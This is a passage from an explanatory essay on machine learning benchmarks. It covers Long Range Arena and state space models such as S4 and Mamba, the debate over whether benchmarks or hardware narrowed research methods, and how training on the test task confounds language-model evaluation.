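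The Image task also removes colour and treats the 256 levels of brightness as separate symbols, so the input doesn't indicate that level 100 is almost the same as level 101. Later work does not always use separate symbols. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) describes the pixels as numbers between −1 and 1, which show how similar two levels are.

Splitting text into characters rather than words makes it longer and much harder to classify. Tay and colleagues mention that, without pretraining, models reach accuracies in the high 80s on film reviews split into words but only in the mid 60s on the same reviews split into characters.

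### The first results

These are the 2020 accuracies of four of the models, in percent:

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 36.1 | 64.0 | 59.3 | 40.8 | 74.9 | 55.0 |
| Plain transformer | 36.4 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 71.4 | 54.4 |
| Performer | 18.0 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 42.8 | 77.1 | 51.4 |
| Sparse Transformer | 17.1 | 63.6 | 59.6 | 44.2 | 71.7 | 51.2 |

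No model did better than guessing on Path-X, so the average score excludes it. Tay and colleagues used the same number of layers and other basic settings for every model, and warned that more tuning might change both the scores and the ranking.

In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues ranked the 11 models (the plain transformer and the ten versions that use less computation or local attention) on different selections of the five remaining tasks. Seven of the models came first on at least one selection. BigBird led when all five tasks were included, the plain transformer led when Pathfinder was left out, and the Sparse Transformer led when ListOps was left out. The last two leads are smaller than 0.1 points, so they mean little. As with SuperGLUE, the different winners were mostly variants of the transformer.

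Much of the difference between the averages came from ListOps, and a guessing rule explains it. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* that the minimum of a long list of digits is usually 0, the maximum usually 9 and the median often 4. A program that always answers 0 is right about 17 percent of the time. One that uses only the outermost operation and gives its most common result is right about 36 percent of the time. The 11 models' ListOps scores fall into two groups, four at 16 to 18 percent and seven at 34 to 37 percent. If the Performer had learned the second rule and scored 36, its average would have been 55.0, level with BigBird's.

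### How S4 works

Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, introduced the model that changed the picture. They called it S4. Its basic component reads a sequence of numbers u, such as the brightness of successive pixels, and updates a list of numbers x, the state, at every step:

x_k = A x_(k−1) + B u_k

y_k = C x_k

The matrix A determines how the old state carries over, B how the new input enters the state, and C how the output y depends on the state. The model learns all three. A layer runs many of these components side by side and mixes their outputs, and a network stacks several layers with nonlinear steps between them.

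If one substitutes the first equation into itself repeatedly, the output becomes a weighted sum of all the inputs so far:

y_k = CB u_k + CAB u_(k−1) + CA²B u_(k−2) + …

An input from j steps ago has the weight CAʲB, wherever in the sequence it occurs. S4 is therefore a kind of convolutional network whose filters are as long as the whole sequence. In training, a computer can apply the filter to all positions at once. When the model generates text or images, it can use the step-by-step form, which takes the same time for each new token however long the sequence is. In the researchers' tests, generation was about 60 times as fast as with a transformer.

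The difficulty is the power Aʲ. Suppose the state is a single number. If A is 0.99, the weight of an input from 16,000 steps ago is multiplied by about 10⁻⁷⁰, so that input has almost no effect. If A is 1.01, the factor is about 10⁶⁹ and the calculation becomes unstable. S4 starts training with a matrix called HiPPO, which earlier work had derived so that the state would store an approximation of the whole past input as a sum of smooth curves. In an earlier state space model, replacing a random A with this matrix had raised accuracy on flattened MNIST digits from 60 to 98 percent, but that model needed far too much memory for wider use. S4's main technical advance was a way of rewriting the matrix that cut memory use by up to 400 times. Part of the theory came later, when Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022) wrote in *How to Train Your HiPPO* that S4's ability to use distant inputs had remained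 unexplained, and derived an explanation.

This design suits flattened pictures. In Path-X, the pixel above is always 128 steps back, so a single filter with a large weight at that distance can pick it out at every position. A transformer with a separate learned marker for each position has to learn the same relationship from many pairs of markers. S4's computation also grows almost in proportion to length, whereas full attention on a Path-X drawing involves 268 million pairs of pixels. The filters S4 learned on Path-X reflected the picture's two-dimensional layout. When Gu and colleagues folded them back into squares of 128 by 128, filters in the first layer covered a few rows and those in the last layer covered whole columns.

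The width of the image can affect which settings work. One simplified variant of S4 failed on Path-X until *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* widened the range of its initial step sizes, which set how quickly the state changes. By the paper's calculation, the range had to include 2/128, where 128 is the number of pixels in each row of the image.

S4 averaged 80.5 percent over all six tasks in the first version of the paper, with 88 percent on Path-X. Small changes to the settings later raised these figures to 86.1 and 96.4. No earlier model averaged above 60 percent, counting a failure on Path-X as 50 percent. S4 also did well on flattened colour images from CIFAR-10. It reached 91.1 percent, compared with 89.5 for a ResNet that received the images in two dimensions, but the ResNet led by 95.6 percent to 93.2 when both were also trained on altered copies of the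 images.

The comparison with transformers was less even, because Gu and colleagues tuned their own model but took most of the transformer scores from the 2020 paper, which had kept its settings uniform and small. Other researchers nevertheless treated the gap as a weakness of transformers, and many new architectures followed. Long Range Arena gave this line of research a prominent benchmark to do well on, but did not start it. HiPPO and the first deep state space models came out of earlier work that also used flattened digits.

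### Pretraining on the benchmark's own data

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) noticed in *Never Train from Scratch* that transformers failed at Long Range Arena but did very well on long inputs in practice, for example in summarising documents and completing code. The models used in practice had all been pretrained, which the benchmark did not allow.

They therefore added a pretraining stage that used no outside data. They took the training sequences of each task without the labels, hid some of the tokens, and trained the model to fill them in. For pictures they hid half the pixels, for text 15 percent of the characters, and for ListOps 10 percent of the symbols. In another version, the model predicted each token from those before it. Only then did they train it on the labels. These are some of their results, along with the earlier scores:

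| Model | Training | Image (%) | Path-X (%) | Average of six tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2020 size | labels only | 42.4 | chance | 53.7 |
| Transformer, 2020 size | pretraining, then labels | 76.0 | 88.1 | 81.8 |
| Larger transformer | labels only | 75.0 | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| Larger transformer | pretraining, then labels | 86.0 | 93.0 | 86.2 |
| S4 | labels only | 88.7 | 96.4 | 86.1 |
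| S4 | pretraining, then labels | 89.4 | 96.9 | 86.8 |

Pretraining raised the original transformer's average score by 28 points, with no change to its design, its size or the pictures. Attention could therefore work on flattened pictures, but the transformer had learned too little from the labels alone about how the pixels fitted together. Longer training alone does not explain the gains, since Amos and colleagues also found them when training with and without pretraining used the same amount of computation.

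The larger transformer closed most of the gap with S4 without any pretraining. It used rotary position encoding, which makes the comparison between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. Together with the larger size and new settings, this added about 21 points to the 2020 average, and pretraining added another 12. The larger transformer also solved Path-X when trained on labels alone, so the earlier failure on that task was partly due to the small size of the 2020 models. To save computation on Path-X, however, Amos and colleagues had to divide the sequence into blocks of 4,096 pixels and let each block attend only to itself and its neighbours.

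They then tested whether S4 needed its special starting matrix. On four of the tasks, they compared S4 with a much simpler model in which A is diagonal, so each number in the state evolves separately. Trained only on labels, the simple model averaged 77 percent and S4 about 83. With pretraining, the models learned from the data most of what the designers had built in by hand. The simple model's average rose to 83.4 percent, slightly above S4 without pretraining and one point below S4 with it. The pretrained S4 filters for Path-X had peaks that lined up with the 128-pixel rows, and those for text were more local than HiPPO's.

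This work received an Outstanding Paper Award from ICLR in 2024, according to a later summary by Amos, Berant and Gupta. It does not attribute all of S4's advantage to training. On drawings of 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 steps, the transformer needed too much computation to run, while pretraining raised S4's accuracy from 67.8 to 87.1 percent. On recordings of single spoken words, which are naturally one-dimensional sequences of 16,000 values, S4 still led by 96.5 percent to 91.5 after both models had been pretrained.

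### How much the tasks depend on distant inputs

Tay and colleagues argued that their tasks required models to combine distant information. They measured the distances between tokens that a trained transformer compared, weighted by attention, and found large distances on every task. But a model may attend to distant tokens without needing to, and they concede in a footnote that a better model might use shorter ranges.

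Miralles-González and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks that could not see far. In each layer, a position received information from only a few neighbours on either side. The last row gives the scores of MEGA, a mixture of attention and moving averages that held the record on the benchmark:

| Neighbours on each side, per layer | Text (%) | Retrieval (%) | Image (%) | Pathfinder (%) | ListOps (%) |
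|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 46.6 | 51.8 | 45.2 |
| 5 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 64.5 | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| 15 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 79.8 | 51.2 | 52.9 |
| 30 | 85.4 | 89.0 | 83.6 | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| No limit (MEGA) | 90.4 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 96.0 | 63.1 |

The text networks have four layers, each covering two neighbours on each side, so they use at most eight characters in each direction, or about three words in total. They still scored 89.0 percent on film reviews, two points more than S4. The Text and Retrieval tasks therefore barely test whether a model can connect distant parts of a document.

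The results for pictures are more mixed. With 30 neighbours and six layers, the Image network can reach 180 pixels each way, or between five and six rows, and it scores within seven points of MEGA. The paper's claim that such a network comes close to the best results is too generous for Pathfinder, where the network scores 72.3 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent and MEGA scores 96.0, so the network gets less than halfway from guessing to MEGA. The group lacked the computing power to test Path-X, the task most likely to need long connections.

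The same researchers also trained several architectures with better methods but no separate pretraining stage. They distorted the CIFAR-10 images, shuffled the order of the numbers in ListOps, added easier Pathfinder images, and had the models fill in missing characters while learning the text tasks. Over the five tasks other than Path-X, a transformer averaged 85.7 percent, S4 84.2, and gMLP, which has a learned weight for every pair of positions, 86.0. Without the better training, the same transformer averaged 65.0. With the better training but a learned marker for each position instead of rotary encoding, it averaged 69.5. In *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) also narrowed the transformer's gap, but they did it by changing attention to favour nearby tokens and smooth patterns rather than by changing the training.

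Long Range Arena favoured state space models by a wide margin, but the layout of the data was only part of the reason. Flattened images and text split into single characters suited models built to take account of the distance between inputs, and the small training sets and the ban on pretraining kept other models from learning to do so. When researchers changed the training but kept the layout, nearly all of the gap disappeared.

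### Whether the attention was well spent

One defence of the benchmark is that state space models turned out to be useful anyway. Gu and colleagues had already tried S4 on ordinary language in 2021. They took a transformer of about 250 million weights, replaced its attention layers with S4 layers, and measured how well the resulting model predicted Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity was 20.95, compared with 20.51 for the transformer and 23.3 for the best earlier model without attention.

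S4's best-known successor is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. S4 uses the same matrices at every step, so it processes every token the same way. Mamba computes some of its matrices from the current token, which lets it store an important name and skip a filler word. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) traces the development from S4 to Mamba. *Mambalaya* (2026) cites Mamba-based language models from several makers, including Jamba, Falcon Mamba and Mistral AI's Codestral Mamba.

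Many of the newer models are hybrids, which alternate Mamba layers with attention. The Mamba layers keep a state of fixed size, so the memory and compute they need for each new token don't grow with the text, while the attention layers can still look up an exact word from much earlier. NVIDIA (2025) uses this design in its Nemotron 3 family, which can read up to a million tokens at once, and cites speed as a main reason. The middle model, Super, has 120 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them for each token, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). The largest has 550 billion and uses 55 billion (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). NVIDIA followed these in October 2026 with the models described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *CLASP* (2026), a paper on attacks against such hybrids, reports that they match or beat pure transformers on standard benchmarks and cost considerably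 less to train and run, although earlier ones were weaker at deep reasoning.

The attention to state space models was therefore not wasted, but it is less clear that Long Range Arena deserves the credit. The hybrids are attractive mainly because they need less computation on long texts, which follows from their equations and could be seen without testing models on flattened images. The benchmark's accuracy scores are also a poor guide to which state space model works best for language. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) had to modify Mamba, the version that succeeded in language models, to make it do well on Long Range Arena, and checked separately that the changes had not harmed its language performance. Anyone choosing between S4 and Mamba by their benchmark scores would have picked the wrong one for a language model. Still, the scores brought state space models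 to many people's notice in 2021, and nobody can say how soon Mamba would have appeared without them.

### Long Range Arena in 2026

The benchmark is of little use to developers of large language models. *BABILong* (2024) explains that the benchmark's tasks do not suit such models without extra training and are too short to test models that read more than 100,000 tokens. *BABILong*'s own tasks hide facts in texts of up to 10 million tokens.

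Researchers who design new layers still report results on Long Range Arena. *WaveSSM* (2026) calls the benchmark widely used and beats S4 on four of its six tasks, but none of the WaveSSM versions can run on Path-X. *LapMerge* (2026) uses the standard data and splits. *SeRpEnt* (2025) reports only ListOps and the two text tasks. This leaves out the flattened pictures, the oddest input format, but keeps the text tasks, which a model can solve a few characters at a time.

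Researchers still use the benchmark's old training settings as well as its tasks. *LUNA* (2025) follows the official settings for each task to keep its comparisons fair, but these date from when transformers did badly on the benchmark. *FLARE* (2025) observes that many of the best models on the benchmark rely on designs specialised for one-dimensional sequences. In its results table, plain attention averages 57.5 percent on five tasks, close to the 54.4 percent reported in 2020. Amos and colleagues had already reached 84.9 percent on the same five tasks in 2023 with a pretrained transformer.

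## Did benchmarks or hardware narrow the range of methods?

Long Range Arena drew researchers towards a new family of architectures. Some sociologists argue that benchmarks had the opposite effect on machine learning as a whole and left it with a single approach. Testing that claim requires evidence that researchers concentrated on fewer datasets and methods, and a way to tell whether benchmarks were the cause. The main rival explanation is computer hardware.

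### Counting which datasets researchers use

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, by Koch, Denton and colleagues, uses records downloaded in June 2021 from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked machine learning papers to their tasks and datasets. Volunteers had entered some of the records, and a program had added others by searching papers for keywords. After removing unreliable entries, the researchers had 26,691 papers that used 2,063 datasets, sorted into 133 tasks such as image generation and sentiment analysis.

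For each task, they measured how unevenly papers used the datasets. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If papers use dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and there are n datasets, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Koch and colleagues multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small numbers of datasets. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose a task has four datasets, and one accounts for 70 of every 100 uses and the others for 10 each. The differences add up to 360, so G is 360/800, or 0.45, and the corrected value is 0.60. The median across real tasks in 2020 was also 0.60.

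In their statistical model, which adjusts for the size and age of each task, concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the example with four datasets, that rise would increase the leading dataset's share from about 61 percent to 70 percent. Concentration grew less in language processing, where even the direction of the trend depended on the details of the model.

Koch and colleagues describe the trend as concentration "on fewer and fewer datasets", but the coefficient can also rise when new, rarely used datasets appear. Adding four datasets to the example, each used once, raises the corrected value from 0.60 to 0.77, even though the leading dataset's share falls from 70 percent to 67. Researchers kept making new datasets that few others used, so some of the rise may come from those additions rather than from a loss of interest in the older alternatives.

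Researchers also borrowed many datasets from other tasks. These are the medians across tasks:

| Field | Use of datasets made for another task (%) | Datasets made for the task itself (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8 | 62.5 |
| Computer vision | 71.9 | 53.3 |
| General methods, such as transfer learning | 74.1 | 52.6 |
| Language processing | 27.4 | 76.0 |

Researchers working on a typical computer vision task had made about half of its datasets themselves, but they mostly used the ones borrowed from other tasks. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.5 percent of papers tested on a dataset made for generating images. Borrowing spreads the effects of a dataset's design, so the size of ImageNet's photographs and its thousand categories can influence networks for tasks that its makers never considered. However, some researchers adapted the datasets they borrowed, for example by adding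 new labels to old pictures.

Datasets from twelve of roughly 400 institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset use, according to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), an interview with Bernard Koch. That count excludes CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because the catalogue of institutions did not list the thesis that introduced them. If they were included, seven institutions would account for more than half.

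Few of the records date from before 2015, by which time AlexNet had already won, so they can't show whether dataset use became concentrated before or after deep learning took over. They also show which datasets people used but not which architectures they tried, and a field could test many designs on one dataset or a single design on hundreds.

### What newer counts add

Researchers have since moved away from ImageNet, the image dataset that dominated the 2010s. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, used a language model to extract the datasets, methods and topics from 104,482 papers at 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Use of ImageNet peaked in 2022. From 2023, the use of three tests for language models rose sharply: MATH and GSM8K, which contain mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice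 examination in many subjects. The number of papers in the collection grew by half between 2022 and 2024, so a shortage of papers cannot explain ImageNet's decline. Researchers had turned to language models, which an image benchmark cannot test, so in this case the choice of benchmark probably followed the choice of method.

Companies that build large models now use many different tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks that 11 companies highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 percent were each used by only one company, and 38.5 percent appeared in a single release. Company announcements are not research papers, and a few tests did become common, so this does not directly contradict the 2021 study. But it counts against the idea that a shortage of benchmarks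 keeps methods alike, since transformers, sometimes mixed with Mamba layers, remained standard while the tests multiplied. Many different benchmarks can still reward the same design if they test similar things. Baack and colleagues report that many of the tests presented as broad measures of knowledge or reasoning mostly cover science and mathematics.

Neuromorphic engineers build chips and sensors that imitate nerve cells, and *LAND* (2026) found that citations of their datasets are very unequal too. Researchers seem able to gather around a few datasets without sharing the same popular graphics chips.

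### The monoculture argument

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks created the conditions for a field with one approach, building ever larger deep learning models. They interviewed 45 researchers, officials and executives, and searched 90,000 papers from 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords of five families of methods. Publications on deep learning rose sharply in 2013. The number on the other families, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks (which represent causes and effects as linked probabilities), stayed level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

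In Koch and Peterson's account, benchmarks led researchers to judge methods by accuracy alone. Earlier papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could earn credit for learning from little data. Tables of final accuracy later replaced these curves. After AlexNet, researchers found they could raise accuracy fairly reliably by enlarging the network and the dataset. The safest way to publish was then to improve the leading method slightly. Large companies had the most data and computing power, and they had little reason to try riskier methods. In 2022 the US government spent more than 6 billion dollars on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least 20 billion. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was "the path of least resistance".

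A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a feedback loop. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. Those networks were also hard to understand, so it was difficult to judge them by theory or explanation, and people relied on benchmarks even more.

The 2024 paper also shows that benchmarks can help an outsider. In DARPA's first speech recognition contest, in 1987, a hidden Markov model, which estimates from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another, narrowly beat a system built on hand-written rules. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The next year, with five more teams competing, the statistical model won easily. For the following 25 years, researchers relied on benchmarks while several families of methods flourished at the same time, so benchmarks alone do not produce a monoculture.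 Koch and Peterson attribute this variety to the computers and datasets of the time, which were too small to give any one family a lasting lead.

Their count of papers stops in 2018 and treats deep learning as one family. It would not show a change from convolutional networks to transformers, so it is weak evidence about the variety of architectures within deep learning. They also overstate the case when they write that there were essentially no major innovations in the design of neural networks after 2017 and before 2021, since the Vision Transformer and HiPPO, the mathematical basis of S4, both date from 2020. A smaller share of papers on other methods also doesn't prove that the field lost something, because deep learning may have worked better.

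### Benchmarks as tests of general ability

People are more likely to lose interest in a method that scores badly on a benchmark if they believe the benchmark tests a general ability. If they take ImageNet as a test of vision in general, a network that does badly on its photographs of dogs and furniture seems to have failed at vision rather than at one task. Raji and colleagues argue that researchers have treated both ImageNet and GLUE as tests of general abilities, and that neither benchmark justifies this.

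They compare the two benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Grover, a puppet monster, walks through a room of carrots and a room of things found on walls, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

Their objection is about construct validity, which is how well a test represents what people say it measures. A test of general vision or language should derive its tasks from a theory of what vision or language involves. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, which people in another field had built for another purpose, and GLUE's makers chose tasks that colleagues found interesting and that were practical to include. The benchmarks also cover too little. About 45 percent of the photographs in the 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States, and only about 1 percent each from China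 and India. Searches in Hindi would have returned quite different pictures, even for ordinary things like spices. GLUE contains only English text and largely ignores how context changes what a speaker means.

Averaging scores across tasks adds to the problem. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80 percent accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, but that someone deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat would want at least 99 percent. The mean of the two scores is little guide to whether either program is useful. Companies have nevertheless presented average scores as steps towards general intelligence, as Microsoft did in January 2021 when one of its models passed the human score on SuperGLUE.

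Raji and colleagues also link benchmarks to the choice of methods. In the 1960s, chess was a common test of artificial intelligence, and researchers concentrated on programs that search through long sequences of moves, neglecting other problems and approaches. ImageNet later drew researchers to deep learning in the same way, and GLUE drew them to BERT. These examples show that methods gained attention by succeeding on a test, but not that a better alternative was available. The paper is a position paper and does not measure how much this focus held back the alternatives.

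The paper suggests limiting each benchmark to a well-defined practical task and adding other forms of evaluation, such as studying a system's mistakes or its use of energy and memory. This would partly address Koch and Peterson's complaint, because a slightly less accurate method could again earn credit for using fewer resources or being easy to understand.

### What a shared test makes possible

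The critics accept that concentration has benefits. Koch and colleagues write that many people need to work on a benchmark before anyone can know whether it is good, and that only a few organisations have access to some kinds of data, such as medical records or recordings from self-driving cars. When a wealthy institution pays for a large dataset, groups with less money can use it. Koch and Peterson go further and credit benchmarks with much of the speed of recent progress, because researchers can use scores to settle in minutes questions that might take years to decide through peer review and theoretical debate.

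Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, explains why common tests mattered so much in artificial intelligence. Its schools had argued bitterly for decades about what intelligence was. Accepting a common test let them set that quarrel aside and compete on the same problem. Campolo cites the statistician David Donoho, who observed that machine learning has succeeded mainly in fields that used common tasks systematically. This suggests that common tasks may help, though fields with clear right answers are easier both to test and to improve. Campolo adds that scores cannot explain why people chose a particular benchmark.

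A shared test can also help a neglected method gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and that people changed their minds only after seeing striking results on a test everyone understood. He thinks this might have taken many more years without benchmarks such as ImageNet. If he is right, the benchmark that critics blame for a monoculture first helped revive an approach the field had almost dropped.

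A lack of shared benchmarks also causes problems. In 2025, most benchmarks were used by only one company, so Baack and colleagues found it hard to compare models across companies. They conclude that the scores served marketing more than measurement.

Rapid progress doesn't guarantee that a field is moving in the right direction. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that shared benchmarks and tools create momentum but narrow the search for new ideas, and that progress is fastest when researchers explore many solutions. The rapid progress of deep learning since 2012 is hard to reconcile with this as a general rule, though it may be true in the long run.

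### The hardware lottery

A separate explanation focuses on shared tools, including chips and programming languages. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

The earliest case is the analytical engine, which Charles Babbage designed in 1837 as a machine that could carry out any calculation. He never built it, in part because nobody could make its parts precisely enough. Nobody took up his ideas when he died in 1871, and engineers rediscovered them about a century after he designed the engine, once they had electronic components.

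Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers invented backpropagation, the usual way of working out how to correct each weight, several times between the 1960s and the 1980s, and by 1989 they had used it to train convolutional networks. The field took more than two further decades to accept deep networks. Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor, or CPU, fetches those numbers from memory through a narrow channel and handles only a few at a time. Graphics processors, developed for games and films, do thousands of simple multiplications at once. In 2012 a group at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four graphics processors.

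Software also favoured the symbolic approach over neural networks. In the symbolic approach, people write down facts and rules for a program to reason with. Until the mid-1990s, many students of artificial intelligence learned LISP and Prolog, which suited this approach because they are good at manipulating logical statements. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, and good tools for writing them became common only after 2000. Even some of the special parallel computers of the 1980s favoured LISP and Prolog.

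Chips for deep learning have since become more specialised, and Hooker thinks this makes it more expensive to try anything else. A new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, so chipmakers design for methods that already have customers. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, writes that specialised chips speed up progress by concentrating effort on ideas that work on them now, but can delay ideas that do not.

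### Capsule networks

Hooker's modern example is the capsule network. A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number, such as how strongly it has detected an eye. A capsule outputs a short list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's length is the probability that the part is present, and its direction represents properties such as angle and size. Capsules were meant to make networks better at recognising rotated objects and keeping track of how parts fit together, which convolutional networks have trouble doing.

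In the version that Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2017, each capsule in one layer predicts the arrow of every capsule in the next. A capsule for a face, say, receives predictions from the capsules for an eye and a mouth. It then gives more weight to those that agree, and repeats the process, typically three times. This is called routing by agreement. At each round the network adds up the weighted predictions into an arrow s and squashes it to a length below 1:

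v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) × (s / ‖s‖)

An arrow of length 10 shrinks to 0.99 and one of length 0.1 shrinks to 0.01, so strong agreement is treated as near certainty and weak agreement counts for almost nothing.

The capsule network for MNIST has 1,152 capsules in its lower layer and ten in its upper layer, one for each digit. Each of the 11,520 pairs of lower and upper capsules has its own 8-by-16 matrix of weights. Graphics processors work best when they multiply a few very large matrices, but here they must multiply thousands of tiny ones and then run rounds of routing one after another. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard examined the problem in a paper on why machine learning systems were "stuck in a rut". According to Hooker's summary of the paper, capsule operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on graphics processors and Google's TPUs.

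This is good evidence of an obstacle, but it doesn't show that the obstacle alone stopped capsule networks. Their benchmark results were also mixed. On MNIST, the 2017 network had an error of 0.25 percent, close to the best of the time. On CIFAR-10, seven capsule networks averaged together had an error of 10.6 percent, when the best convolutional networks were below 3 percent. The inventors suspected that capsules tend to represent everything in a picture, which is easy with a digit on a blank background and hard with a photograph. A researcher could have given up on capsule networks because of the CIFAR-10 score, the slow training or both.

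### Telling the two explanations apart

Benchmarks and hardware are difficult to separate because the size of a benchmark's inputs affects how much hardware a method needs. It helps to split the time a network takes for one picture into two parts:

time = N / R

N is the number of operations, which depends on the architecture and the input. R is the number of those operations the chip performs per second, which depends mainly on how well the architecture suits the chip. Attention between all the pixels of an ImageNet photograph has an enormous N on any machine, whereas capsule routing is slow on a graphics processor because R is low.

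The effects of benchmark and hardware multiply. Suppose two designs need the same number of operations, but one uses half of a chip's top speed and the other only a twentieth. If a training run on small pictures takes the first design 5 minutes, it takes the second 50, which is still tolerable. If each picture has 49 times as many pixels and the work grows in proportion, the runs take about 4 hours and 41 hours. A design that suits the chip poorly can therefore be practical on a benchmark of small pictures but impractical on one of large pictures, even on the same chip.

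Capsule networks would have faced both problems on ImageNet. Applied unchanged to images of 224 by 224 pixels in a thousand classes, the MNIST layout would have about 346,000 lower capsules, 346 million pairs of lower and class capsules, and 44 billion weights. A designer would avoid this, for example by shrinking the image in earlier layers as ResNet does, but that means redesigning the network before the first test.

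Better evidence comes from cases in which only one of the two factors changed. MNIST had been public for twelve years when Dan Cireşan and colleagues returned to it in 2010. They used existing methods (backpropagation, distorted training images and plain networks without convolutions) but trained much larger networks than before on graphics processors. The error fell to 0.35 percent, the best result up to then. Since the benchmark was the same, the improvement came mostly from the hardware, which allowed more layers and far more training.

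That result did not set off the boom in neural networks. Koch and Peterson date the rapid growth in publications to 2013, as does *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the deep learning revolution. By then researchers had known for several years that graphics processors could speed up neural networks, but a network first beat every other method on ImageNet in 2012. Most likely, hardware made the method competitive and researchers adopted it because of the benchmark result. This is only one episode, though, and ImageNet also supplied the million labelled photographs that such a large network needed.

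The speech recognition contests of the 1980s followed a similar course. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but computers had been too weak and recordings too scarce to train them well. Faster machines made the models practical, and they then outperformed rule-based systems in DARPA's test.

The benchmark can also matter when the hardware stays the same. The Vision Transformer overtook ResNet when Google's researchers trained both on more photographs, with no new type of chip. Software can also make up for a method's poor match with a chip. Mamba's changing matrices rule out the fast convolution that S4 used in training, so Albert Gu and Tri Dao wrote a program that keeps most of the work in the graphics processor's fastest memory. That program made Mamba practical for large language models. Capsule networks may have lacked only a similar effort, but their score on CIFAR-10 gave people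 little reason to make one.

A direct test would be to train a neglected design and a popular one on small and large pictures, using both CPUs and graphics processors. If the neglected design were less accurate even with all the time it needed, slow chips would not explain that result. If it were equally accurate but slow only on graphics processors, the hardware lottery would be the better explanation. If it were slow on every machine once the pictures became large, the better explanation would be the input format.

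Even this would not settle what happened in the past, and Hooker admits that it is hard to model how an idea would have done on different hardware. A design that takes ten times as long to train allows about a tenth as many experiments on the same budget, so hardware that runs it slowly can also leave it less well tuned.

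## Do language-model benchmarks steer research the same way?

Researchers built an ImageNet network for one task and trained it on that task's pictures. A language model learns from text taken from much of the internet, then answers questions from hundreds of benchmarks without further training. Mathematics problems, medical cases and computer code all enter the model as sequences of tokens, so these benchmarks differ less in input format than older ones did. But a score now also depends on how well the model's training happened to prepare it for the test. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay compares such a model to a student who may have crammed for the exam. Andy Zhang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues found in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025) that most models come with no public figures on how much of a test was in their training data, so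 outsiders usually cannot check.

### Training on the test task

Researchers agree that test questions should never appear in the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the milder practice of using knowledge of what a test is like when preparing a model. For example, developers added instructions and responses to the pretraining text of Qwen and OLMo 1.7, rewrote some of the text for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering, and chose the mixture of texts for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by how it affected benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard all this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

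To measure its effect, they tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion weights on MMLU, the multiple-choice examination, and GSM8K, the collection of mathematics problems. They described each model's accuracy A by

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computation used in pretraining, c marks the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of a guess. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal computation. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

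They then trained every model on the same material before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. They also recreated the gap by giving this training only to copies of the older models, which then beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K.

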